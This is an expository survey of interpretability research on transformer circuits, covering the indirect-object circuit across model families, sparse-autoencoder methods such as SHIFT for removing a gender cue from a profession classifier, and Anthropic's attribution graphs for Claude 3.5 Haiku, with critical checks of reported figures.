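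They then replaced a head's output with a vector along the direction they had found. Scaling the vector one way made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second. Because the vector contained no information about the names, this confirms the 2022 finding that the signal is mainly about position. It also shows that researchers can control the signal without taking anything from another sentence.

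Merullo and colleagues applied knowledge of the indirect-object circuit to a task in which the model has to recall an item from a list. GPT-2 small does worse as the list gets longer, and its accuracy varies widely with the item's position. They found that the model marks list positions in a three-dimensional part of the residual stream, which becomes crowded when there are many items. They used this finding to change the model's activations or weights, which often improved accuracy by over 20 per cent. Ordinary testing would reveal the failure but not the crowding. However, the task is synthetic and the model is small.

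### Larger models and other families

Two tasks that share heads in GPT-2 Medium may not do so in larger models. In a preliminary check, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* compared the ten most important heads for the names task with the ten most important for the colours task. The tasks had five of these heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several of the XL heads copied words in both tasks.

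In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the indirect-object circuit in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step of the circuit, they compared the effect of ablating the expected heads with that of ablating every head that could influence the step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the full effect, and the heads that write the answer accounted for more than 70 per cent.

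The steps also stayed stable while the models trained on 300 billion tokens, even though individual heads changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, and other heads took over. A list of heads can therefore go out of date with further training while the description of their roles still holds. With the DoubleIO prompts, by contrast, the heads stayed the same and the verbal description failed, but Tigges and colleagues were testing a more detailed description than the three-step algorithm.

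Unlike the GPT-2 small circuit, the smallest Pythia circuit had no duplicate-token heads. The Pythia counterparts of GPT-2 small's negative name movers lowered the logit of the wrong name instead of the right one, so they helped the model answer correctly. All the Pythia models share an architecture and training data, so the agreement between them is weak evidence about other model families.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a head that Tigges and colleagues had described as a previous-token head in the smallest model. Across 150 samples of ordinary text, it gave the previous token the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. They found the discrepancy when they used an automated agent to work out the roles of heads by experiment. The GPT-2 small circuit is now a weaker test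 of such agents, because Claude Opus 4.1, the language model this agent used, could list the circuit's heads and their roles from memory.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models from different training pipelines, each of which uses about a billion parameters per token. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, ablated each group and measured how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. A different group mattered most in each model:

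| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Group that mattered most | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | previous-token heads | −82 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | S-inhibition heads | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | name movers | −18 |

In Pythia 1B, ablating the name movers and S-inhibition heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name on average. Ablating the name movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points, which seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, but other heads may have compensated, as they do in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues also counted a head only if it had a measurable effect on the answer, whereas Xu chose heads by where they attend. The large effect of the previous-token heads is hard to interpret too, because such heads are useful for many things besides this task.

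Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57 per cent of the time and concludes that the model can't do the task. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3 per cent on similar prompts, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also describes the model as nearly perfect when scored by logit difference. Xu doesn't explain the conflict, which is a further reason for caution.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, ablated attention heads in three Pythia models and three Qwen2.5 models, the largest of which have about 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Ablating a single head removed at least 89 per cent of the logit difference in every Qwen2.5 model, while removing 80 per cent in Pythia took two to five heads. Venkatesh concludes that Qwen2.5's design concentrates the circuit and makes it easier to study.

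Alternatively, the crucial heads may not be specific to the task. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models they are in the first layer, and ablating that layer's heads also destroyed the models' ability to recall facts such as capital cities. Ablating a head that does basic processing for every later layer would produce the same result. Venkatesh's models also began with logit differences of only 0.3 to 1.4, compared with about 4 for Pythia 1B in Xu's test. The experiments locate important heads but don't show that those heads carry out the steps found in GPT-2 small.

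### An audit of GPT-2's failures

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, started from GPT-2 small's mistakes on indirect-object prompts and looked for activation patterns that accompanied them. They recorded 24,576 sparse autoencoder features from the middle of the network on 300 prompts and compared the features' activations on failed and successful prompts.

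The model succeeded on 239 prompts, or 79.7 per cent. This is far below the 99.3 per cent from 2022 because the two studies counted success differently. Wang and colleagues counted how often "Mary" scored higher than "John". Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the text and counted a success only if the first word it produced was "Mary", so a continuation such as "to the" was a failure even if the model ranked "Mary" far above "John".

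Of the 24,576 features, 146 differed significantly between failures and successes. The feature with the largest difference was on average 56 times as active on the failed prompts as on the successful ones. Its automatically generated label refers to cryptographic keys, but it responded to the word "keys", which appeared in 45 prompts where one person gives another "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these (93.3 per cent), but on only 7.5 per cent of the rest.

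Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first thought that the cryptographic meaning was interfering with the circuit. They then ran three checks:

- They removed the feature from the model's activations. Accuracy on the 45 prompts should have risen if the feature caused the failures, but it fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent.
- They trained simple classifiers to predict failure. The score they used is the probability that a classifier ranks a random failure above a random success, so guessing gives 0.5. The 100 best features scored 0.927 and the raw activations 0.929.
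- They repeated the study with five random samples of prompts. The failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75 and 93.3 per cent, but this feature came top in only one of the five.

The effect of the word is therefore well established, but the feature doesn't explain it. A more ordinary explanation is that "gave the keys to" often continues with a phrase like "the car", which the paper's scoring would count as a failure. The paper doesn't report which words the model produced instead of the name, so this is a guess.

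Counting the failures for each object would have revealed the same problem without the autoencoder. The top feature was active on 42 failed prompts and three successful ones, the same counts as for prompts containing "the keys", so it seems to add no information beyond whether those words are present. Among the other 255 prompts, only 19 failed and only five features differed significantly. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no clear explanation for those failures.

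## Removing a gender cue from a profession classifier: SHIFT, its precursors and later tests

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They then removed most of the classifier's reliance on gender with a method they call SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). SHIFT did not need any labelled biographies of female professors or male nurses, whereas the 2023 correction of GPT-2 medium's colour answers worked only because someone had marked the wrong colours in every prompt.

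### When two rules fit every label

If a spurious feature accompanies the right label in most training examples but not all, the exceptions distinguish it from the feature the classifier should use. For example, if the biographies included a few male nurses, training would penalize a classifier that relied on gender. Researchers can give such exceptions more weight in training, or optimize accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. They can also use gender labels to erase gender from the model's activations. Marks and colleagues note that nearly all existing methods need data of this kind.

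In the classifier's training data, a rule based on profession and a rule based on gender give the same label to every biography, as the two parenthesis rules did on the training strings of Li and colleagues. Testing the classifier on more biographies from the same source wouldn't show which rule it had learned, since both rules would be right about those too. Someone has to supply the missing information about what the classifier is for, and in SHIFT a person does this by looking at the features the classifier uses.

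Marks and colleagues describe two practical situations where the problem could arise. In the first, the examples of each class come from different sources. If all the X-rays showing pneumonia came from one hospital, for instance, a classifier could learn to recognize the hospital. In the second, a language model is trained on human feedback for tasks that are hard for people to check. The answers people approve of and the answers that are actually good may then earn the same reward, so training can't favour one over the other.

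### Text in the corner and birds on the wrong background

Researchers had already removed known cues from image classifiers. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the logical formulas of Mu and Andreas with descriptions in ordinary English. For each neuron, their program takes the image regions that activate it most and searches for the description d with the highest score:

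score = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here E stands for the image regions. The first term is high when a person is likely to describe those regions as d. The second term lowers the score of vague phrases that people use for almost any neuron, and λ, which they set to 0.2, controls how much. They estimated both probabilities from 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 neurons. *CoSy* (2024), a later evaluation of such methods, notes that needing this dataset limits the method's use on tasks the dataset doesn't cover.

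Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and created a spurious feature by printing the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. The network scored 58.8 per cent on test images that each carried a random class name, compared with 69.9 per cent on images without the misleading text. Of the 1,024 units examined, 300 had descriptions containing "text", "word" or "letter".

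The researchers deleted these units one at a time, starting with those whose removal did the least harm on held-out training images. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, a little under half of the gap. Applying the same procedure to all the units, whatever their descriptions, raised accuracy by less than one point, so the descriptions helped. But the researchers used the misleading images to decide when to stop deleting, and without that information the gain was 3.1 points.

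Marks and colleagues say SHIFT was inspired by a different study, *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023). The paper is about CLIP, a network that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with texts such as "An image of a Chihuahua" and choosing the closest. Its representation of an image is a sum of contributions from its layers and attention heads, so researchers can compare each head's contribution with text directly.

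Gandelsman and colleagues found that the last four attention layers account for most of the direct effect on the output. They used a program called TextSpan to describe the 64 heads in those layers of a medium-sized CLIP model. For each head, TextSpan searches 3,498 descriptions for the one along which the head's output varies most between images. It then removes that direction from the head's output and searches again. The top descriptions for one head were all places, such as Seoul and the Arizona desert, and those for another were shapes.

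They tested whether these roles were useful on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. CLIP often misclassifies a waterbird on land. They used the descriptions to label the heads by hand, then replaced the contributions of all the location heads with their averages. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classifies least accurately. As a control, they ablated ten random heads and reported the best result of five attempts.

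| CLIP model | Unmodified | Without location heads | Without ten random heads (best of five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (smallest) | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H-14 (largest) | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

Removing the location heads beat the control in all three models, but the gain ranged from 6 points in the largest to 25 in the mid-sized one. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) argues that TextSpan's descriptions don't show whether a head represents the background itself or an association between the background and the kind of bird. Ablating a head that represents the background removes knowledge needed for other tasks, such as recognizing "a photo of a landbird on ocean".

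In both studies, the researchers knew the cue in advance and searched for components that matched it. Marks and colleagues wanted a method that would also work when nobody had identified the cue, so they had to find the components the classifier used before working out what those components represented.

### Sparse autoencoders

Because heads and neurons are hard to interpret, Marks and colleagues instead used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of features:

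x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and each f is a number that measures how active that feature is on the current input. The vector b is a constant. The last term, ε(x), is the error, meaning the part of the activation that the features fail to reproduce. If x̂ is everything on the right-hand side except the error, training minimizes

‖x̂ − x‖ + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

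The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, so only a few features are active on each input. Because a feature can be inactive on most inputs, it can specialize in something narrow enough for a person to recognize. The transcoders used in later work imitate the computation of an MLP layer instead of reconstructing an activation.

Marks and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model with 70 million parameters. They trained 19 autoencoders on about 2 billion tokens of text. One was for the token embeddings, and each layer had three, for its attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, for a total of over 600,000.

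The errors account for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues keep them in the circuit as separate nodes. The features and the error add up exactly to the original activation, so the model behaves as before until someone intervenes. Keeping the errors as nodes also shows how much of a circuit runs through parts that nobody can yet interpret.

Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable features and neurons were on a scale from 0 to 100. The most important features for the biography task averaged 81.5, random features 52.8, and the most important neurons for that task 36.0. The raters came from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this influenced the results and expect that ratings from a random sample of people would vary more.

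### From 600,000 features to a circuit

Marks and colleagues measure a feature's effect by patching its activation from a to a′ and recording the change in some score m:

indirect effect = m(x, with a set to a′) − m(x)

In a grammar task, x might be "The teacher" and a′ the feature's activation on "The teachers". The score is then the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A biography has no natural counterpart like "The teachers", so Marks and colleagues ablate the feature by setting a′ to zero. Their score for the classifier is the negative log probability it gives to the right label.

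Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every feature. Attribution patching, a method from 2022, estimates it from the gradient instead:

indirect effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇ₐm

If a feature has an activation of 2 and the score rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, switching the feature off should lower the score by about 0.6. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the features at once. But the estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from a to a′, which is often untrue. Carter and colleagues used the same kind of estimate for their activation atlases.

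Marks and colleagues found the estimates generally good but too small in the earliest parts of the model. They therefore used a slower version that computes the gradient at ten points between the two activations. This was practical because the model was small.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, studied these errors in larger models. They found that the error for a given component tends to be similar from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many prompts doesn't remove it. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total. Errors on a single prompt also tend to have the same sign, so Zhang and colleagues measure a small sample of components exactly and shift the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. They use their remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

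In Gemma-2-9B (9 billion parameters), this reduced the average error on three tasks by 17 to 26 per cent, compared with spending the same computing time only on exactly measuring the components with the largest estimates. They also applied the method to a 32-billion-parameter model. They caution that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit, because the components may interact.

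After estimating the effects, Marks and colleagues keep every feature or error node whose effect exceeds a threshold, which is 0.1 for the biographies. They estimate the effect of a connection in a similar way, combining the earlier node's influence on the later one with the later node's influence on the score. The threshold for connections is 0.01. Because biographies have no common template, the researchers add up a feature's effects over all the positions in a text and then average over texts. Each feature therefore appears only once in the circuit, regardless of where in a biography it was active.

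Marks and colleagues first checked the method on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. They acknowledge that this comparison favours the feature circuits, because each error node stands for a whole vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, since the earliest features respond to particular words that may not appear in the test sentences.

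A circuit small enough for a person to annotate may explain much less than a larger one. For the athlete sentence, the circuit interpreted by hand had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and where the relative clause begins and ends, then promote matching verb forms.

### The four steps of SHIFT

SHIFT starts with a trained classifier, its training data and autoencoders for the underlying language model. It then proceeds as follows:

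1. Find the circuit of features that affects the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the intended task.
3. Ablate the features judged irrelevant.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still ablated.

The biographies came from Bias in Bios, a 2019 dataset that labels each person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues took Pythia-70M's residual stream activations after the second-to-last layer, averaged them over all the tokens in each biography, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. They did not change the language model's weights. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

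The circuit contained 67 features. To judge each one, the researchers looked at the passages of general text where it was most active and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. Many features detected gendered pronouns or names. One was active on words associated with women in women's biographies and made the model more likely to predict "husband" or "née", so they ablated it. They kept a feature that was active on "nurse" and "RN", the abbreviation for registered nurse, and another that responded to passages about science and academia. They judged 55 features irrelevant and kept the other 12.

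The table gives the results on the balanced set. Gender accuracy measures how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, with "professor" counted as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
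| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

The original classifier had learned to recognize gender much more than profession. Ablating the 55 features removed most of its dependence on gender. Retraining it on the same biased biographies then brought its profession accuracy level with that of the oracle, a classifier trained on the balanced data with the correct professions. Retraining presumably helped because most of the information about gender was no longer available to the classifier.

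Marks and colleagues chose the features without looking at the balanced labels, so the edit tested a prediction made in advance and was a stronger test than the intervention on the colour task. They also selected the classifier's training settings based on the performance of the original classifier and the oracle, not on SHIFT's.

The edit lowered accuracy on the groups that the original classifier handled well. Because the groups are equal in size, we can calculate the accuracy on each half of the balanced set from the profession and gender scores. On female professors and male nurses, accuracy rose from about 24.5 to 84.5 per cent. On male professors and female nurses, it fell from 99.3 to 92.5 per cent, then recovered to 95.1 with retraining. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because gender perfectly predicted profession in these two groups, and the oracle scores only 92.4 per cent on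 them. Marks and colleagues don't report how the ablations affect the language model on other text, which would matter if the model were used for anything besides this classification.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Concept bottleneck probing is the strongest simple method in the table. Marks and colleagues chose 20 keywords related to the two professions, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". They represented each biography only by its similarity to these words in the model's activations, then trained a linear classifier on the 20 similarities. This method needs neither an autoencoder nor a circuit, yet it improves profession accuracy by about two-thirds as much as retrained SHIFT. It works without examples of male nurses because the person picking the keywords supplies the information about the intended task, as the person judging features does in SHIFT.

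Marks et al. also planned to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons. They used the gender labels in the balanced set to choose 55 neurons to ablate instead. They call this a skyline because it uses labels that SHIFT doesn't have. Its profession accuracy was still only 75.5 per cent. The autoencoders therefore helped a great deal, both by making the units readable and by separating gender from profession well enough to remove one without the other.

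The feature skyline used the same labels to choose 55 of the circuit's 67 features. Its profession accuracy was identical to SHIFT's, and Marks and colleagues conclude that their judgements were highly informative. But any two choices of 55 must share at least 43 features, so a close match was likely. They don't report ablating 55 of the 67 at random, a test that would have shown how much the judgements added.

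SHIFT's apparent lead over the feature skyline in worst-group accuracy is also doubtful. If the skyline's three scores all came from the same four equal-sized groups, its profession and gender scores would imply an average accuracy of 92.8 per cent on the two gender-profession combinations seen in training and 84.2 per cent on the other two. But its worst-group accuracy is given as 62.9 per cent, and whichever pair that group belonged to, the other group in its pair would need an accuracy above 100 per cent to produce the average. At least one of the published figures must therefore be wrong or come from a different sample.

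The experiment lacks a more obvious baseline, which is to delete names, pronouns and words like "husband" from the biographies and retrain the classifier. Someone who suspected a gender cue could do this without extra labels or knowledge of the model's activations. It might have worked nearly as well as SHIFT, because many of the ablated features detect these words. SHIFT has a clearer advantage when nobody suspects the cue, but the experiment didn't test this, because the researchers had put the cue there themselves and knew to look for it.

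### What the circuit adds to a list of features

SHIFT ablates features but not the connections between them. Marks and colleagues describe judging each feature by the text that activates it and the words it promotes, and they don't mention its place in the graph. A ranked list of features would apparently have been enough for this repair. The causal measurements were still essential because they narrowed over 600,000 features to 67, few enough for a person to inspect.

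The connections might help with features whose role is unclear. For example, a feature that is active on hospital vocabulary but gets most of its input from female names would be suspicious. *Sparse Feature Circuits* doesn't test whether seeing the connections improves people's judgements. The connections were more useful in the paper's analysis of automatically discovered behaviours. When Marks and colleagues traced how Pythia-70M predicts "to" before a verb, they found two separate mechanisms. One responds to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "excited to", and the other responds to an object between the first verb and "to", as in "asked us to".

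That part of the study found thousands of circuits with almost no human involvement, by grouping passages that produced similar internal states in the model. But the program left the features unlabelled, and Marks and colleagues describe evaluating these circuits as an open problem. The bottleneck is therefore SHIFT's second step, in which someone has to decide what each feature represents and whether the classifier should use it.

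### Replacing the person

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated this step by using another language model to filter the candidate features for interpretability. It applied SHIFT to Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Autoencoders that scored well with the filter usually scored well without it (correlation 0.81), so a program can compare autoencoders without anyone reading the features. The correlation doesn't show that a language model could replace a person in noticing a cue that nobody expected.

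Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, went further and removed the judge altogether, citing the cost and possible biases of using a language model. They train a separate classifier to predict the spurious feature, such as gender, and use it to find the autoencoder features that carry most of that information. After ablating these features, they calculate the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

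score = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

The three quantities are the classifier's accuracy on the intended task after the ablation, before it, and when trained directly on that task. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score 0.86 in the 2024 experiment with male professors and female nurses, compared with 0.69 for concept bottleneck probing and 0.44 for the neuron skyline.

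The SAEBench version needs labels for the cue, so it tests something narrower than SHIFT. It measures how well an autoencoder separates a known cue from the intended signal, not whether a person would have discovered the cue. Anyone with such labels could also use one of the ordinary methods that SHIFT was meant to make unnecessary.

SAEBench broadens the range of examples by using Amazon product reviews as well as biographies. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests whether several autoencoders together do better than one. It applies the score to four pairs of professions in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, ablating the 20 features most related to gender. The combined autoencoders usually matched or beat the single ones on SAEBench's tests, but the simplest way of combining them did poorly at removing spurious features.

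A companion test in SAEBench measures damage to other concepts. As *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains, the test trains one classifier for each of four related classes, then ablates the features that matter most to one of the classifiers. If the autoencoder separates the classes well, that classifier's accuracy should fall much more than the accuracy of the other three does on average. The test repeats this with between 2 and 500 ablated features. It covers the kind of side effect that *Debiasing CLIP* raises, but only among closely related classes.

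### When the autoencoder lacks the right features

A person can judge only the features that an autoencoder has learned. An autoencoder trained on general text may have no feature for a cue that is rare in that text, even if the cue is common in the classifier's data. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to solve this by further training general autoencoders for every layer on text related to the task. They collected 8 million tokens of this text by searching Pythia's training data for passages similar to five biographies from Bias in Bios.

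| Autoencoders used in SHIFT | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| Specialized | 90.2% | 88.5% | 53.4% |
| General, with retrained classifier | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Specialized, with retrained classifier | 93.4% | 89.5% | 51.9% |

The specialized autoencoders raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points before retraining, but by only half a point afterwards. The 12.5-point gain may come partly from how Muhamed and colleagues selected features. They used the balanced gender labels instead of human judgement, and tried ablating between 1 and 200 features, keeping the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a development set. Their figures for the general autoencoders match those Marks and colleagues published for features selected by people. If Muhamed and colleagues took these figures from the earlier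 paper, the results being compared differ in selection method as well as in autoencoders.

Their experiment with missing features is more informative because it tests SHIFT with incomplete autoencoders. They repeated the procedure with only the first 4,096 of the 32,768 features in each general autoencoder. Profession accuracy fell from 88.5 to 80.5 per cent and worst-group accuracy from 76.0 to 48.6 per cent, even though they had labels to help them choose what to ablate. Adapting the reduced autoencoders to biographies raised the two figures to 89.6 and 78.8 per cent.

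Retraining the classifier did not make up for the missing features. With the reduced general autoencoders, its gender accuracy was still 68.8 per cent after retraining, so it could evidently detect gender from parts of the activations that no remaining feature described. In a real case with an unknown cue, researchers would have no balanced test set to reveal this.

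## Attribution graphs and the interventions they suggested in Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to trace how features act on one another while a commercial language model answers a single prompt. SHIFT had not used these connections between features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and evaluates it mainly on a small 18-layer model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. They drew diagrams of the connections, called attribution graphs, and used them to predict which changes inside the model would change its answer, and often what the new answer would be.

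### Replacing neurons with features

To follow how one feature affects another, the Anthropic researchers used transcoders, which imitate MLP layers, instead of sparse autoencoders. Theirs was a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

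a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

and the reconstructed output of the layer's MLP is

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalizes both reconstruction error and feature activity. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalized reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent, so it misses a substantial part of the MLP layers' output.

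Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the 18-layer model completes with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduces the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can hide real steps. In this case it leaves out how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer, which the longer graph shows.

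Replacing the model's MLP neurons with the features gives a replacement model. In the 18-layer model, the replacement and the original agreed on the most likely next token for 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers chose prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. Because the two models disagreed on half the prompts, researchers can't use the replacement to explain a particular answer without some correction.

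### A graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues make the correction separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the part of each MLP output that the features fail to reproduce, and add it back as error nodes, much as Marks and colleagues did in their feature circuits. They also fix all attention patterns, and the scaling factors that normalize the residual stream, at their values from that run. The resulting "local replacement model" has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. However, it may compute them by a different mechanism, and the two models can diverge if anything changes.

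With attention and scaling fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 5 and its weight to a Texas feature is 0.4. The edge is then 5 × 0.4 = 2, and adding up all the edges into the Texas feature gives its activation before the threshold. These attributions are exact for the local replacement model, whereas attribution patching gives approximate effects. But they describe the original model only to the extent that the two models work in the same way.

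Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the total influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

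A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so a researcher labels the features by hand, as in SHIFT, then groups those that seem to play the same role on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough. The boxes in the published diagrams are these groups. The diagrams leave out many features that the researchers considered necessary but uninteresting, such as those that mark a prompt as about mathematics.

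An attribution graph is built for a single prompt, and its error nodes, attention patterns, scaling factors and set of active features are all specific to that prompt. It is therefore narrower than the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues derived from many sentences built on the same templates. Researchers need a second graph or an experiment to show that the graph for a question about Dallas also applies to one about Oakland.

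### Testing a graph in the original model

Because the graph describes a substitute, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses and test them by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They use a method called constrained patching:

1. Choose a group of features, a new activation for them and a last layer for the intervention.
2. Calculate what the MLP outputs up to that layer would be with the changed features.
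3. Run the model with those MLP outputs held at the calculated values and attention patterns fixed as before.
4. Let the later MLP layers respond normally, and record the other features and the output.

Holding the MLP outputs in place prevents the researchers from counting a feature's effect twice, but it also makes some of the agreement with the graph automatic. Suppose that in the graph, feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a word more likely. Suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights used to draw the edge. If B lies within the range of layers held in place, the result is guaranteed. To test the graph, the researchers have to look further along the chain, at C and the word. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard the model's output as the most important check. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring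 the effects of interventions, so they could not change the groups to fit the results.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence in the attribution graph that the model both finds the state first and then the capital, and uses a memorized link between Dallas and Austin. Features for "Dallas", and to a lesser extent features for "state", activate a group of Texas features. Separately, features for "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through a group labelled "say Austin". The graph also has an edge from Dallas to "say Austin" that bypasses the Texas features.

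The researchers then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to −2 times their original activation. Before any intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98 per cent. The table shows the effects that the graph implies alongside the outputs that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports.

| Group inhibited | Expected effect on other groups | Most likely next words |
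|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" does not | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
| Texas | "say Austin" weakens | nothing above 11%, Austin 6% |
| capital | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, Texas does not | Texas 66% |
| say a capital | "say Austin" weakens | Texas 76% |
| state | Texas weakens somewhat | Austin 91% |

When the researchers inhibited the "Dallas" features, the model named the capitals of other states, as we would expect if it still had the instruction to give a capital but had lost the information about which state. When they inhibited the "capital" features, it named the right state instead of a city. Both results fit the graph. The result of inhibiting the "Texas" features fits less well. The "say a capital" features stayed at full strength, so we might have expected the model to name another capital, as it did without "Dallas", but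 its most likely words included "located" and "not".

The best test was a substitution. If the answer depends on an intermediate Texas step, replacing Texas with another state should produce that state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph for the same question about Oakland and identified its California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with features from prompts about four other cities, inhibiting Texas at −2 times its original activation in every case:

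| City in the second prompt | Features injected | Strength | Answer to the Dallas prompt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The researchers had to inject the last three groups much more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that because these places are not US states, their features may fit less naturally into a circuit that is processing a question about a state.

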